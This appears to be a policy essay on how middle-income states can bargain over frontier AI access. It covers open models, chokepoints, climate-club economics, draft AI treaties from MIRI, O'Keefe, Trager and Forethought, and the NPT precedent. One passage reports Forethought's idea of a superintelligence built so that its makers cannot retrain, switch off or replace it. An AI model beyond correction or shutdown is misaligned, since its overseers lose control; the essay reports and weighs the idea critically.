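A simple example shows how much alternatives are worth. A state without frontier AI, the buyer, negotiates with a seller over access to the best models. The deal would be worth a total of 12 to the two sides, and both get nothing without it. In the standard solution, proposed by John Nash in 1950, each side receives what it would have had without a deal plus half of what the deal adds, so each gets 6.

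Now suppose the buyer could use an open-weight model worth 7 to it. The deal adds only 5, so the buyer ends with 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 and the seller with 2.5. In general,

buyer's payoff = (total value + buyer's no-deal payoff − seller's no-deal payoff) / 2

The seller's alternatives matter just as much. If the seller could rent the same computing capacity to another customer for 4, the buyer would get 7.5 with the open model and 4 without it. While AI chips are scarce, a seller usually has another customer. A country with a large market, such as India, therefore has less leverage than its population suggests, though it should have more if chips become plentiful.

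Nash's solution may overstate the value of an alternative. In a later model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, the two sides take turns making offers. If a party has to leave the talks for good to use its alternative, the alternative helps only if it is worth more than the deal the party would have got without it. The buyer would then get 7 instead of 9.5, because an open model worth 5 would not improve its deal. But a country can run an open model while the talks continue, so 9.5 is probably the better estimate.

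The open model makes the buyer richer but also harder to persuade. Suppose the seller wants the buyer to sign a limit that would leave the buyer worse off by 8. Without the open model, the seller could offer 9 of the 12 and the buyer would be better off signing. With the open model, the buyer can get 7 by refusing, so even an offer of the whole 12 would fail, because it would leave the buyer with only 4 after the limit. A middle-income government with good open models is therefore freer to stay out of a treaty, but less likely to be offered much to join.

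Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models are close to the frontier. It put September's best open model three points behind the closed leader on a capability index, at 60 percent of the price. Based on the length of tasks that models can complete, it estimated the lag at about 4.4 months. Both open and closed models could do jobs of under eight hours, but only closed models could do jobs of eight to twelve hours. A value of 7 out of 12 may well be too low for a clinic or a tax office, but it may be too high for a bank under attack from people with newer models.

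An open model also needs chips. If the seller's government can cut off chips as well as the service, it can reduce that 7 to whatever the buyer can get from the chips it already has.

### A component nobody else makes

A supplier state can get the same result by worsening the seller's alternative instead of improving its own. Suppose the buyer has no open model but makes a component that the seller's chip industry cannot replace. If talks fail, the buyer withholds the component and the seller loses 7, which makes the seller's no-deal payoff −7. The buyer therefore gets (12 + 0 + 7) / 2 = 9.5, as it did with the open model.

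Withholding also hurts the supplier. If it would lose 3 in sales, its payoff falls to 8. If the seller would also retaliate with tariffs that cost the supplier another 6, its payoff falls to 5, less than the 6 it would get with no threat. So whether a chokepoint gives leverage depends on everything else the two countries exchange, which for the Netherlands or South Korea includes American military protection.

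The seller's loss also shrinks over time as it finds or builds a substitute, and a threat encourages it to start, so a supplier might get more from a chokepoint it never mentions than from one it uses. The supplier also can't use the same leverage several times. If a firm already charges the highest price its customers will bear, its government has little left to trade for a treaty clause. If the government wants the clause anyway, the firm may have to accept a lower price, and it will object.

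### Free riding

In the models discussed so far, the seller can refuse access. But the main benefit of a limit on AI is a lower risk of catastrophe, and no one can withhold that from a country that does not sign. Governments are therefore tempted to leave the burden to others.

Access to AI can overcome this only if outsiders do not get it, because the incentive to sign is the difference between what members and outsiders get. Suppose a state gains 5 from access and loses 3 by accepting the limit. Signing leaves it 2 better off if only signatories get access, but 3 worse off if every country does. If outsiders can use a substitute worth 4, membership adds only 1 in access, which is less than the 3 the state would lose, so it stays out.

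In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett showed how severe the problem can be. No world government can make states comply, so an agreement lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simple version of such a model has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort by any country is worth 1 to each of the ten, and the cost to the country making it is half the square of its effort. Each outsider chooses the effort that is best for itself, while members choose the efforts that are best for them as a group.

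| Signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

Every country would be far better off with ten members than with none, but a country that left the full agreement would get 81.5 instead of 50. Countries would keep leaving until three members remained. A member would then get 11.5 whether it stayed or left, and a fourth country would not join because its payoff would fall from 15.5 to 14. Three members achieve only about 12 percent of the possible gain. Barrett's general finding was that a treaty of this kind can attract many members only when cooperation would add little to what countries do anyway.

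In *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements* (1997), Barrett added a threat to stop trading with outsiders. The threat can sustain full cooperation, and if it works nobody has to carry it out. But it must be credible. In a group of ten countries, three that stopped trading with the other seven would mostly hurt themselves, whereas nine could cut off one with little harm to themselves. An agreement should therefore take effect only once enough states have joined to make the threat credible.

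William Nordhaus estimated how large the penalty for staying out of a climate agreement would have to be. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) models a world of 15 regions, in which club members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all imports from outside. With no tariff, no stable club made more than minimal cuts. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few percent was enough to bring in most or all of the regions. At $100 a ton, many regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. Nordhaus applied the tariff to all imports because a duty on their carbon content alone would have hurt outsiders too little.

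The penalty for staying out has to exceed what members give up by keeping their promises, so an AI club would need a much larger gap in access between members and non-members to enforce a long pause than to enforce mandatory testing. If the club withheld only the newest models while good open ones remained available, its penalty could be too small for the same reason that a carbon duty is.

### When the penalty is access to AI

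Models of climate agreements assume that every country adds to the problem, but two countries build nearly all frontier AI. A stable agreement among only three countries would do little for the climate, but it might work well for AI if it included the United States and China. This weakens the bargaining position of other states, since nobody needs to pay for a signature that doesn't affect the risk. A middle-income state's signature becomes more valuable if the cap on training falls low enough that more countries could break it, or if developers could escape the cap by moving their chips abroad.

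The threat to withhold chips should also be easier to believe than Barrett's trade ban, because a seller with a waiting list can refuse one country and sell to the next. Even a small club could therefore carry out the threat. A ban on chip sales would also prevent the punished state from training a dangerous model if it left that state without enough chips. Some draft AI treaties include trade penalties partly for this reason.

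The penalties differ in how long they last. A company can switch off a model service within hours, but chips that a country already owns keep working for years, and nobody can take back published weights.

A limit also reduces the value of the club's reward. A pause on frontier models gives open models time to catch up, whereas a carbon price does not make access to members' markets less valuable. If open models start four months behind and developers may keep training them up to the frozen frontier, the members' advantage could be mostly gone within a year. Gan's rate of diffusion suggests a similar result. To keep outsiders interested, the club would therefore have to offer chips, cheap computing capacity or skilled help as well as models, or else restrict open-weight releases.

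Middle-income governments have reason to worry about that last possibility. In the bargaining example, the open model raised the buyer's payoff from 6 to 9.5. An agreement that took the model away would lower the payoff by 3.5, even if the treaty guaranteed access on the old terms. Many of the best open models are Chinese, and US-Chinese rivalry is one reason they exist. If the two governments agreed on limits and stopped competing for customers, a country such as Indonesia might face less danger from AI but lose its best alternative to an American supplier.

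For now there are two competing clubs. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories, and in July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan, a middle-income state, has joined both, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The US State Department drafted a letter telling Pax Silica's signatories that they cannot also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations, but it is unclear whether the letter was sent. A state can play one club against the other only while neither demands exclusive membership, or while each fears losing that state.

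### How the frontier premium changes the bargain

The quality of a buyer's alternative depends on how AI progresses. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) sorts the possibilities by the speed of frontier progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy and that keep improving with more compute. The developers learn to block distillation, in which a rival trains a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs. The United States keeps its lead in chips, partly through export controls, and the gap between American and Chinese systems widens. Washington then has the ability and a reason to keep the best models from foreigners, while allies lobby for graded access.

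The other three scenarios are Tiered Access (slow progress, large premium), Transform or Die (fast progress, small premium) and Adopt for Advantage (slow progress, small premium). In the last two, a country can get nearly the best AI from several sources, and its success depends mainly on how well it uses that AI. The world may move from one scenario to another. The two variables are also connected, since progress that depends on huge amounts of compute tends to be fast and to favour the leader.

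Winter-Levy concludes that leverage at a supply-chain chokepoint is valuable in "almost every technological future", and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. The bargaining formula helps to explain why. If a large premium cuts the value of the open model to 2, the buyer gets 7. If the buyer also controls a component that the seller would lose 7 without, the buyer gets another 3.5, for a total of 10.5. With a small premium and an open model worth 11, the buyer gets 11.5 without a component. The component would still add 3.5, but the buyer would hardly need it. If cheap AI from older chips were good enough for everyone, the seller would also lose less without the component, so the component would add less.

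AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), an earlier article by Anton Leicht, makes a similar point from the seller's side. A wide gap gives a great power more leverage over countries that need its models, while a narrow one makes it pointless to restrict access to them. Access also depends on how the great powers see AI. If they treat it as a weapon, other countries have to be indispensable and show that they can guard secrets to get it, whereas enough revenue to buy it is all a country needs if they treat it more like oil.

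However, a small premium does not guarantee many suppliers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) instead considers whether models become interchangeable and how much capital it takes to enter the market. In its "Brent Crude AI" scenario, models are interchangeable, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. A middle-income buyer would then pay a competitive price but could still lose its supply if the few producers, or their governments, acted together.

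### States without a chokepoint

Most middle-income states would find it hard to follow the advice to find a chokepoint. A chokepoint gives leverage because few countries have one, so the strategy cannot work for a hundred of them. Chokepoints also take a long time to create. Winter-Levy cites Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that succeeded. A government that started now could be too late for the negotiations that matter, and would have to guess which component AI will need in the 2040s.

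These states can more easily improve their own alternatives. A ministry can write software that can switch between models, keep tested copies of open weights, and secure some chips where no single foreign government can stop them. These steps raise the buyer's no-deal payoff, which counts as much in the formula as damage to the seller. They would not hurt Washington or Beijing, and they are less likely than a threat to provoke retaliation.

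Forethought suggests another approach, which is to adopt frontier AI widely so that AI companies would lose more from a cut-off. Hirschman's reasoning counts against this for a smaller economy. If Kenya's hospitals and banks came to depend on one American model, the company's loss from a cut-off would rise by a small fraction of its revenue, and Kenya's would rise by much more. Heavy use might still be worthwhile for its economic benefits, but it would add to a country's leverage only if the country were a very large customer or could switch quickly.

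A state can also bargain over which side it takes. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes emerging economies as increasingly important partners, customers and suppliers, and argues that the United States has a short and probably shrinking period in which to shape how its technology spreads. If that is right, Washington has a reason to offer India, Indonesia or Brazil good terms soon. Waiting would make sense for the buyers if they expect open models to keep up, but not if they expect the premium to grow.

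A country that commits itself to one side gives up part of this advantage. Chatham House acknowledges that taking a side gives quick access to the best technology without the cost of developing it, but warns that a junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change, and may have to adopt the patron's standards. Leicht, writing in AI Frontiers, expects the poorest countries to have particularly little leverage, and notes that AI is likely to most disrupt the skilled digital work that many of their people have moved into.

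How much a country's ratification is worth depends on the treaty's rule for taking effect. If the treaty takes effect once its members have 90 percent of the world's AI compute, Kenya and Peru are irrelevant to whether it does. If it needs 60 ratifications, the last few governments needed to reach that number can ask for something in return. They can ask for less if many other countries could take their place, just as a supplier can charge less for a component that several firms make.

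### Should they pool their resources?

Countries with little bargaining power might gain more by working together. Leicht has worked out the most ambitious version of this idea, in which allied democracies build their own frontier model. He estimates that this would take about $500 billion over four years and about three million current Nvidia chips, and he expects the price to rise by around $100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group is the European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, and it includes no middle-income states.

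The argument is that nothing else fully protects a country if the frontier premium becomes large. Every other strategy depends on open models keeping up, the United States continuing to sell, or enough of the profits going to the countries that use AI. Leicht compares the model to a warplane, which a government buys for security rather than a financial return. In bargaining terms, the members would be paying to secure a high payoff if no deal is reached.

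The members would need American chips and, at first, American coding tools, and Washington could refuse both. Leicht says they should threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory until Washington cooperates, but he doubts that governments will do any of this. He would prefer that allies integrate with the American AI industry and supply what it lacks. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that the race middle powers can win is the one to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks the integration plan as a recipe for "further capture" of European industry. Hirschman would have asked which side could more easily replace the other, and an American lab that needs factory data could probably find some outside Europe.

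Brookings recommends industrial AI instead. Europe, Japan and South Korea are strong in manufacturing and robotics, and American companies are less dominant in industrial AI than in general-purpose models. China is ahead on scale and price, so the group should concentrate on hospitals, power grids, ports and other systems where buyers care who controls the supplier. Binding, reciprocal public procurement would guarantee customers for the companies involved. The group would share large training runs and computing infrastructure, while each member would keep control of its own applications and use open-weight models as a fallback.

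Brookings expects this plan to cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, although it sounds much more modest than Leicht's. Current European and national programmes could plausibly provide only tens of billions. The plan would also depend on American hardware. Japan's Noetra project, which Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. The main financial difference is that a half-finished procurement scheme could still produce useful hospital software, while a model two years behind the frontier would be worth little more than one anyone can download for free.

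The choice between the plans depends mostly on the frontier premium. If it stays small, a joint frontier model would duplicate what members can get almost free. If it becomes large, the industrial systems that Brookings wants would run either on American models that Washington could withhold or on much worse models. The plans also treat chokepoints differently. Brookings says the group should not use its supply positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation the group is trying to avoid. Even if the group makes no threats, Brookings expects that Washington might restrict chips, tighten cloud contracts or use security ties to discourage members.

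If states without frontier AI built a frontier model together, a treaty would have to bind one more developer, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, an extra team usually makes the race more dangerous. But a group with a serious project could offer to stop it in return for guaranteed access. The frontier states would value that offer more than a promise from countries with no project to stop.

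Neither plan works unless the members stay together. Suppose five states start a project that is worth 3 to each of them and fails if any one leaves. Washington can end it by offering one member slightly more than 3, even though the project is worth 15 to the group. Leicht expects that the United Kingdom, South Korea and Japan might prefer their own deals with the United States. Gideon Rachman is sceptical of the whole idea in his Straits Times column *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). The summary above the column calls smaller nations "already dangerously dependent" on the great powers. By Hirschman's logic, the countries that most need a coalition are also the least able to withstand punishment for joining it.

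Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should lead. Governments could make a coalition harder to break by designing projects that survive the loss of a member or two and by giving benefits only to those who stay, as Nordhaus's club would on a larger scale.

Middle-income states are mostly absent from these plans, and a group of them would have less to withhold than one that includes the Netherlands and South Korea. The most realistic way for them to pool their influence may be to buy together. An AI company can ignore one finance ministry that wants a guarantee against sudden cut-offs, but would find it harder to ignore twenty that ask for the same clause in every contract. A company gives up much less by offering this guarantee than by supplying scarce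 chips, so the group might get it even while other customers are waiting for capacity. The company's government would still have to agree, since Washington could order a supplier to break its contract.

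## Draft AI treaties: who leads them and what they offer the states that join

Researchers have drafted several international agreements on AI since 2023, and the drafts differ first in who would start them. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the United States and China in charge. Another proposal, from the group that described the Vassal's Wager, would have middle powers begin without either superpower. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) would start with the United States and its democratic allies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organization that would certify whether each country enforces minimum safety standards. Forethought proposes a bargain between the United States and its allies with no binding limit on AI.

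| Plan | First members | What members give up | What members get | What outsiders face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | United States and China | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chips | Lower risk, supervised compute | No new chips, import bans, sanctions |
| Middle-power coalition | States with 20% of world output and 20% of population | Dangerous AI research, some AI trade with outsiders | Lower risk, joint defence against retaliation | Penalties that rise to full isolation |
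| Chips for Peace | United States and allies | Lax rules for frontier AI, chip sales to outsiders | Models, compute, training or cash | No frontier chips or software |
| Certification | Any founding group | Lax rules for civilian frontier AI | Access to members' markets, help with monitoring | Import bans, chip controls |
| Forethought's plan | United States and rich allies | The option of helping China | Frontier AI, assurances about its use | No assurances |

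Readers of these drafts can check whether the duties fit together and whether each state that a plan needs would have a reason to join, but they can't tell from the text whether a government would sign it. MIRI itself wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### An agreement led by Washington and Beijing

An Executive Council would govern the MIRI agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles, the Council's first and perhaps only members would be the United States and China. It would act by unanimous consent, so each country would have a veto. It would set budgets and policies, approve short-notice inspections and be able to overrule the technical body that monitors the chips. The full text allows for other member states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", which fits the Netherlands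 or South Korea much better than Brazil or Nigeria.

Most countries would join late on the path to adoption that MIRI describes. The United States and China would first exchange information, then test ways of checking each other and negotiate the limits. India, for example, would join after that and receive a nearly finished text. It could still bargain if the founders badly wanted its signature, but MIRI considers it vital to bring in the countries that already hold very large numbers of AI chips. It proposes offering those countries inducements, then imposing sanctions if the inducements fail. A country with few chips could expect smaller inducements.

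Members could go on running today's models, and the draft makes exceptions for narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. But its controls would also apply to organizations much smaller than frontier developers. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. So a team in Bengaluru that wanted to train a mid-sized model for Indian languages would need the consent of two foreign governments.

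The draft's limits on cluster size and training compute work well together. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. Someone with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring could complete a run that inspectors ought to see, but would need years to complete a forbidden one. Better training methods would make these limits less effective, which is why the draft also restricts research.

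Users would also lose something under the research restrictions, which cover more efficient AI chips and new ways of making them. A hospital in Lima would keep the model it has, but better hardware would no longer make that model cheaper to run. Software that runs existing models more cheaply appears to remain legal, as long as it does not also make new ones much easier to train.

In return, members would get a lower risk of catastrophe and access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work. Wealthier members would give lower-income ones technical assistance and share the cost of monitoring, which MIRI expects to weigh most heavily on small economies. Since that help covers an expense the agreement creates, only the lower risk and the computing time would leave a poorer member better off than before. The value of the computing time would depend on how much the founders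 promised and for how long.

A state that stayed out of the agreement could not buy new AI chips, and members would ban imports of its AI services. Its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete, so staying out would hurt it more each year. If it tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and help the others ensure that it kept no capacity to pursue superintelligence, so it could lose the use of its largest data centres. A country with no such data centres would risk much less by joining.

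MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept all this. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union, and notes that the Second World War at its peak cost the United States more than 40 percent of its annual GDP. In the scenario MIRI finds plausible, one superpower is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate. Other governments could hold almost any view. The draft needs middle-income states to comply, but they would not have to be convinced first because the two superpowers could offer them benefits or sanction them.

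### A coalition that begins without either superpower

The middle-power plan assumes that neither superpower will act first. Members would accept a verification system like MIRI's, control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services. If an outsider pursued more dangerous research, members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, arguing that the research amounted to an armed attack. Because members would publish the red lines in advance and act together, outsiders could predict the response, and any retaliation would fall on all the members rather than on one.

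The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of world output and 20 percent of world population. Until then, governments could show they were willing to take part without provoking anyone, and no small group would have to confront the United States or China alone. Barrett recommends this kind of participation threshold in work on trade sanctions.

The European Union and India would pass it together. The figures below are rounded from 2025 estimates by the International Monetary Fund and the United Nations, with output at market exchange rates.

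| Group | Share of world output | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 5.5% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| European Union and India | 21.5% | 23.3% |
| European Union, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same six, with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34% | 21% |

Adjusting output for local prices raises India's share and lowers Europe's, but the total stays above 20 percent. At market exchange rates, the total is only slightly above 20 percent, and without Italy the EU and India would fall short, with about 19.3 percent of world output.

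Without India, the EU would need partners with another 1.2 billion people to meet the population requirement, and adding five rich allies would bring the group to only 9 percent of the world total. The group could meet the requirement by adding Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, middle-income states with more than 200 million people each. High-income countries, including the United States, have only about 17 percent of the world's people, so no coalition of rich states could bring this agreement into force. That gives large middle-income states more influence than they have in any of the other plans. India could ask for the most, since the rich group would need about four other large countries to replace it.

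However, output and population are poor measures of power over AI. Together, India, Brazil, Germany, the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Canada and Spain would pass both tests, but they would lack ASML, TSMC and the South Korean memory makers. German firms supply important parts for ASML's machines, but the coalition's export controls would still be much weaker than if the Netherlands or Taiwan joined. A threshold that also required some share of the chip supply chain would better suit a plan that relies mainly on export controls.

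The plan also gives early members little material reason to join. Until a superpower signed, they would be restricting AI services from the only two countries that build frontier models. Membership would become more attractive as more of their trading partners joined, but the first members would bear the costs before then. The later penalties would cost them far more. China is Brazil's largest customer, for example, so a Brazilian government would have to be extremely worried about AI to help isolate China's economy. Under the plan, each superpower is meant to eventually see a chance to hurt the other by joining, and the last one outside would then have to give in.

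One critic objected that Washington could press members one at a time and make it attractive for each to leave early, without ever having to fight the coalition as a whole. On the figures above, it could stop the EU and India from reaching the threshold by winning over Italy alone.

Alex Amadori, who worked on the plan, agreed that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. Amadori argued that the plan ultimately needs leaders who are deeply convinced of the danger. A government would be hard to tempt into defecting if it expected even the best outcome of the race to leave its country effectively dismantled by an all-powerful United States.

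Heavy exit penalties would probably make governments more reluctant to join, and the remaining members would have to impose them while under American pressure themselves. Belief in the treaty is a better way to keep members in, but perhaps few governments have it. A finance minister who expects to buy excellent AI cheaply from a friendly United States has strong reason to take Washington's offer.

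The critic also doubted that economic penalties would stop a superpower that thought superintelligence was two to five years away. Amadori found this reasonable and would be surprised if a coalition formed so quickly that it never needed any of its deterrent measures. The economic measures might then slow the superpowers' programmes and give members time to prepare military deterrence. So a government that signed for safety might later face a military confrontation with a nuclear power. For most middle-income states, this risk seems a stronger reason to stay out than any loss of AI services.

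### Access in return for restraint

Benefit-sharing is central to O'Keefe's Chips for Peace. Its members would make three commitments: to regulate their own frontier AI to common safety standards, to share the benefits of safe systems, and to keep advanced chips and large-scale cloud computing from states that refuse the first two. The shared benefits would compensate members for the other duties, and the export controls would prevent outsiders from undercutting the rules. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. These countries would form the core, but most states could join if they accepted all three commitments. If a member broke the rules, the other members could expel it and cut it off from frontier hardware and software.

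A middle-income member would give up fairly little, because models without dangerous capabilities fall outside the regime and its own developers would mostly carry on as before. It could choose among subsidised access to models, help in adapting them to local needs, dedicated computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in defining these benefits and to help shape the agreement from the start, whereas under MIRI's plan they would join after the superpowers had negotiated. How much the richer members would pay is undecided, and China might offer technology with fewer conditions.

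Trager and colleagues rely more on trade. Their International AI Organization would certify a country if its national regulator enforced minimum standards for civilian frontier AI. Certified states would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require such bans, so a member that kept trading with an outsider would risk losing its certificate. This would make punishing a rule-breaker the default, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid it rather than to carry it out.

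The national regulators would deal with companies, which should reassure frontier states that fear for their firms' secrets. A government without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor firms on its behalf, which would give developing countries a cheap way to comply. Trager and colleagues also want non-frontier states on the board, so that developing countries would have a say. They suggest that a small group could begin alone if wider talks were slow.

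But the import ban could hurt a country that has no AI industry. Suppose China had no certificate, and a Vietnamese furniture maker used a Chinese open model to design its chairs. A certified country could refuse the chairs because uncertified AI had contributed to them. The buyer would then lose access to an export market by using the same cheap open model that improved its position in the bargaining example. Customs officers could block AI services more easily than chairs, where the rule would be very hard to enforce because nothing about a chair shows which model helped design it.

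The burden of any such agreement depends on how much computation a training run can use before the rules apply. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found proposals with thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, including one from Trager and colleagues at 10^24. A cluster of 16 H100s would reach the lowest threshold in about two days and the highest in about 50 years. The lowest would bring many university laboratories in Brazil or India under the treaty, while the highest would probably exempt every middle-income state for now.

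Scholefield and colleagues favour a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes would audit models above the threshold and could pause their development. The institutes they list are all in rich places, such as the United Kingdom, Japan and Singapore. A middle-income government might have to rely on other countries' auditors to judge whether a model was safe for its own population.

### What to share, and how to take it back

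*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) groups the benefits that frontier states could offer into three kinds: resources for developing AI (compute, data, skilled people and know-how), access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. Frontier states could make any of these conditional on safety rules.

Compute is in many ways the most useful of these, because a country can use it to train, adapt or run whatever models it needs. For the same reason, it is the riskiest to give away. Suppose a coalition gave a country 10,000 H100s to run models for its public services. At roughly one chip per thousand users, OpenAI's ratio in 2025, the chips could serve ten million people. In about three days, they could also perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's agreement would allow in a training run. A country given enough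 chips to help its national health service could therefore use them to break the treaty.

O'Keefe worries that a state might accept chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep both. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing can narrow the gap between a leading state and a lagging one enough to tempt the lagging state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. This risk applies mainly to states already near the frontier. Ten thousand chips would not make Kenya a contender, though smugglers might move them to a country that was one. The risk of misuse applies to more states, because a few chips are enough to run a dangerous model.

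Cloud computing reduces these risks. The provider keeps the chips, can check whether a customer is training a large model, and can stop the service if the customer breaks the rules. But it could also stop the service during a dispute over tariffs. If the chips are located in the recipient's own country, hospitals that rely on them are safer from a sudden cut-off, but the provider cannot easily respond to a breach.

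A compromise would be to put the chips in the recipient's country, fit them with hardware that blocks large training runs, and let the provider disable them only after an independent body had found a breach. Dennis and colleagues discuss such hardware controls but caution that they need substantial further research. Requiring an independent finding would be politically difficult because Washington would have to accept that it could not disable American chips on its own.

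A provider might also set conditions that go beyond safety, such as forbidding the recipient to develop competing models or requiring it to use one company's cloud. If a frontier state withdrew promised benefits after a country had built its public services around them, that country would be worse off than if it had never relied on them. Dennis and colleagues therefore want commitment and accountability mechanisms in any scheme that aims to make recipients more independent.

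Money avoids most of these difficulties. A government could spend it on teachers or electricity, and export controls could still restrict which chips it bought. But getting frontier states to pay is difficult. Dennis and colleagues note that only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. They also report that between January 2020 and September 2023, the US Export-Import Bank approved nearly $8 million to help foreign buyers purchase American AI. At 2025 prices, that would buy about 250 H100s.

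Benefit sharing may also duplicate what markets already provide. Dennis and colleagues observed in early 2025 that most of the world could download models near the frontier for free. But Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* that billions of people could miss out on meaningful access. Both could be right, since a free model is of little use to a clinic without reliable electricity or a computer to run it. Electricity, equipment and training would help that clinic more than another model would.

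The stricter a treaty's limits, the more it has to attract members with the benefits that are most dangerous or most expensive to share. Under a treaty that requires testing, frontier states could promise members early access to each new model, but during a long pause they would have to offer compute, skills or cash instead.

### Help against China in return for assurances

Forethought proposes that American allies offer support rather than restraint. They would supply chips and chipmaking equipment and back American foreign policy. In return, they would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American firms and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought says that if Washington refused, the allies should be willing to sell the chips and equipment to China instead. It acknowledges that this is far outside what governments would currently consider.

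Forethought suggests two safeguards in case a United States with superintelligence breaks its promise. The first is to give allies "kill switches" that could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The second is to design the superintelligence to refuse to help the United States crush other countries. This second safeguard would be fully binding only if the United States could not retrain, switch off or replace the system, and Forethought concedes that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to an AI. The allies would also have to verify that no group of people and machines could overcome the system, which Forethought compares to predicting who would win a civil war.

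Middle-income states can do little of this. Indonesia cannot redirect advanced chips to China because it does not make them, and Kenya cannot buy a meaningful stake in an AI company. A threat to use Chinese AI might be more believable from Indonesia than from Japan, which depends on American military protection, but Washington would lose less if Indonesia carried it out. India is a partial exception because of its size and its value to the United States as a partner against China.

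Under another part of the plan, Malaysia or Brazil could host secure data centres in exchange for guaranteed access to frontier models. Forethought also argues that much of the gain from AI may go to the owners of factories, expertise and customer relationships, most of which are outside the United States. That could help a manufacturing economy such as Vietnam's if several AI companies competed to supply it. It would help less in a country whose main export is office work that the models can do.

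The second safeguard could matter most to states with nothing to trade. Forethought suggests that allies should argue for military AI that obeys international law. If such a rule protected every country's sovereignty, Kenya would benefit as much as Britain without having offered anything in return. But the allies would be negotiating for themselves, and the United States would find it easier to accept a rule that protected only named partners. It could then most easily coerce the countries left off that list.

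## What earlier treaties show about trading restraint for access

No government has tried any of these drafts, but several of them copy older treaties with a long record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries civilian nuclear technology if they renounced nuclear weapons. The Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries to stop using chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Smaller states have also written arms treaties without the great powers, much as the middle-power plan proposes for AI.

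### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV guarantees members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls for those who have it to help the others, particularly developing countries. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

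Mexico proposed much of the language behind these promises in 1967, although it had neither a bomb nor a nuclear industry. It had influence because the superpowers wanted a broad membership and had not finished the text. Once the text was finished, the treaty needed ratification by its three sponsors (the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain) and any forty other countries, so Mexico could have obtained very little in exchange for its signature alone.

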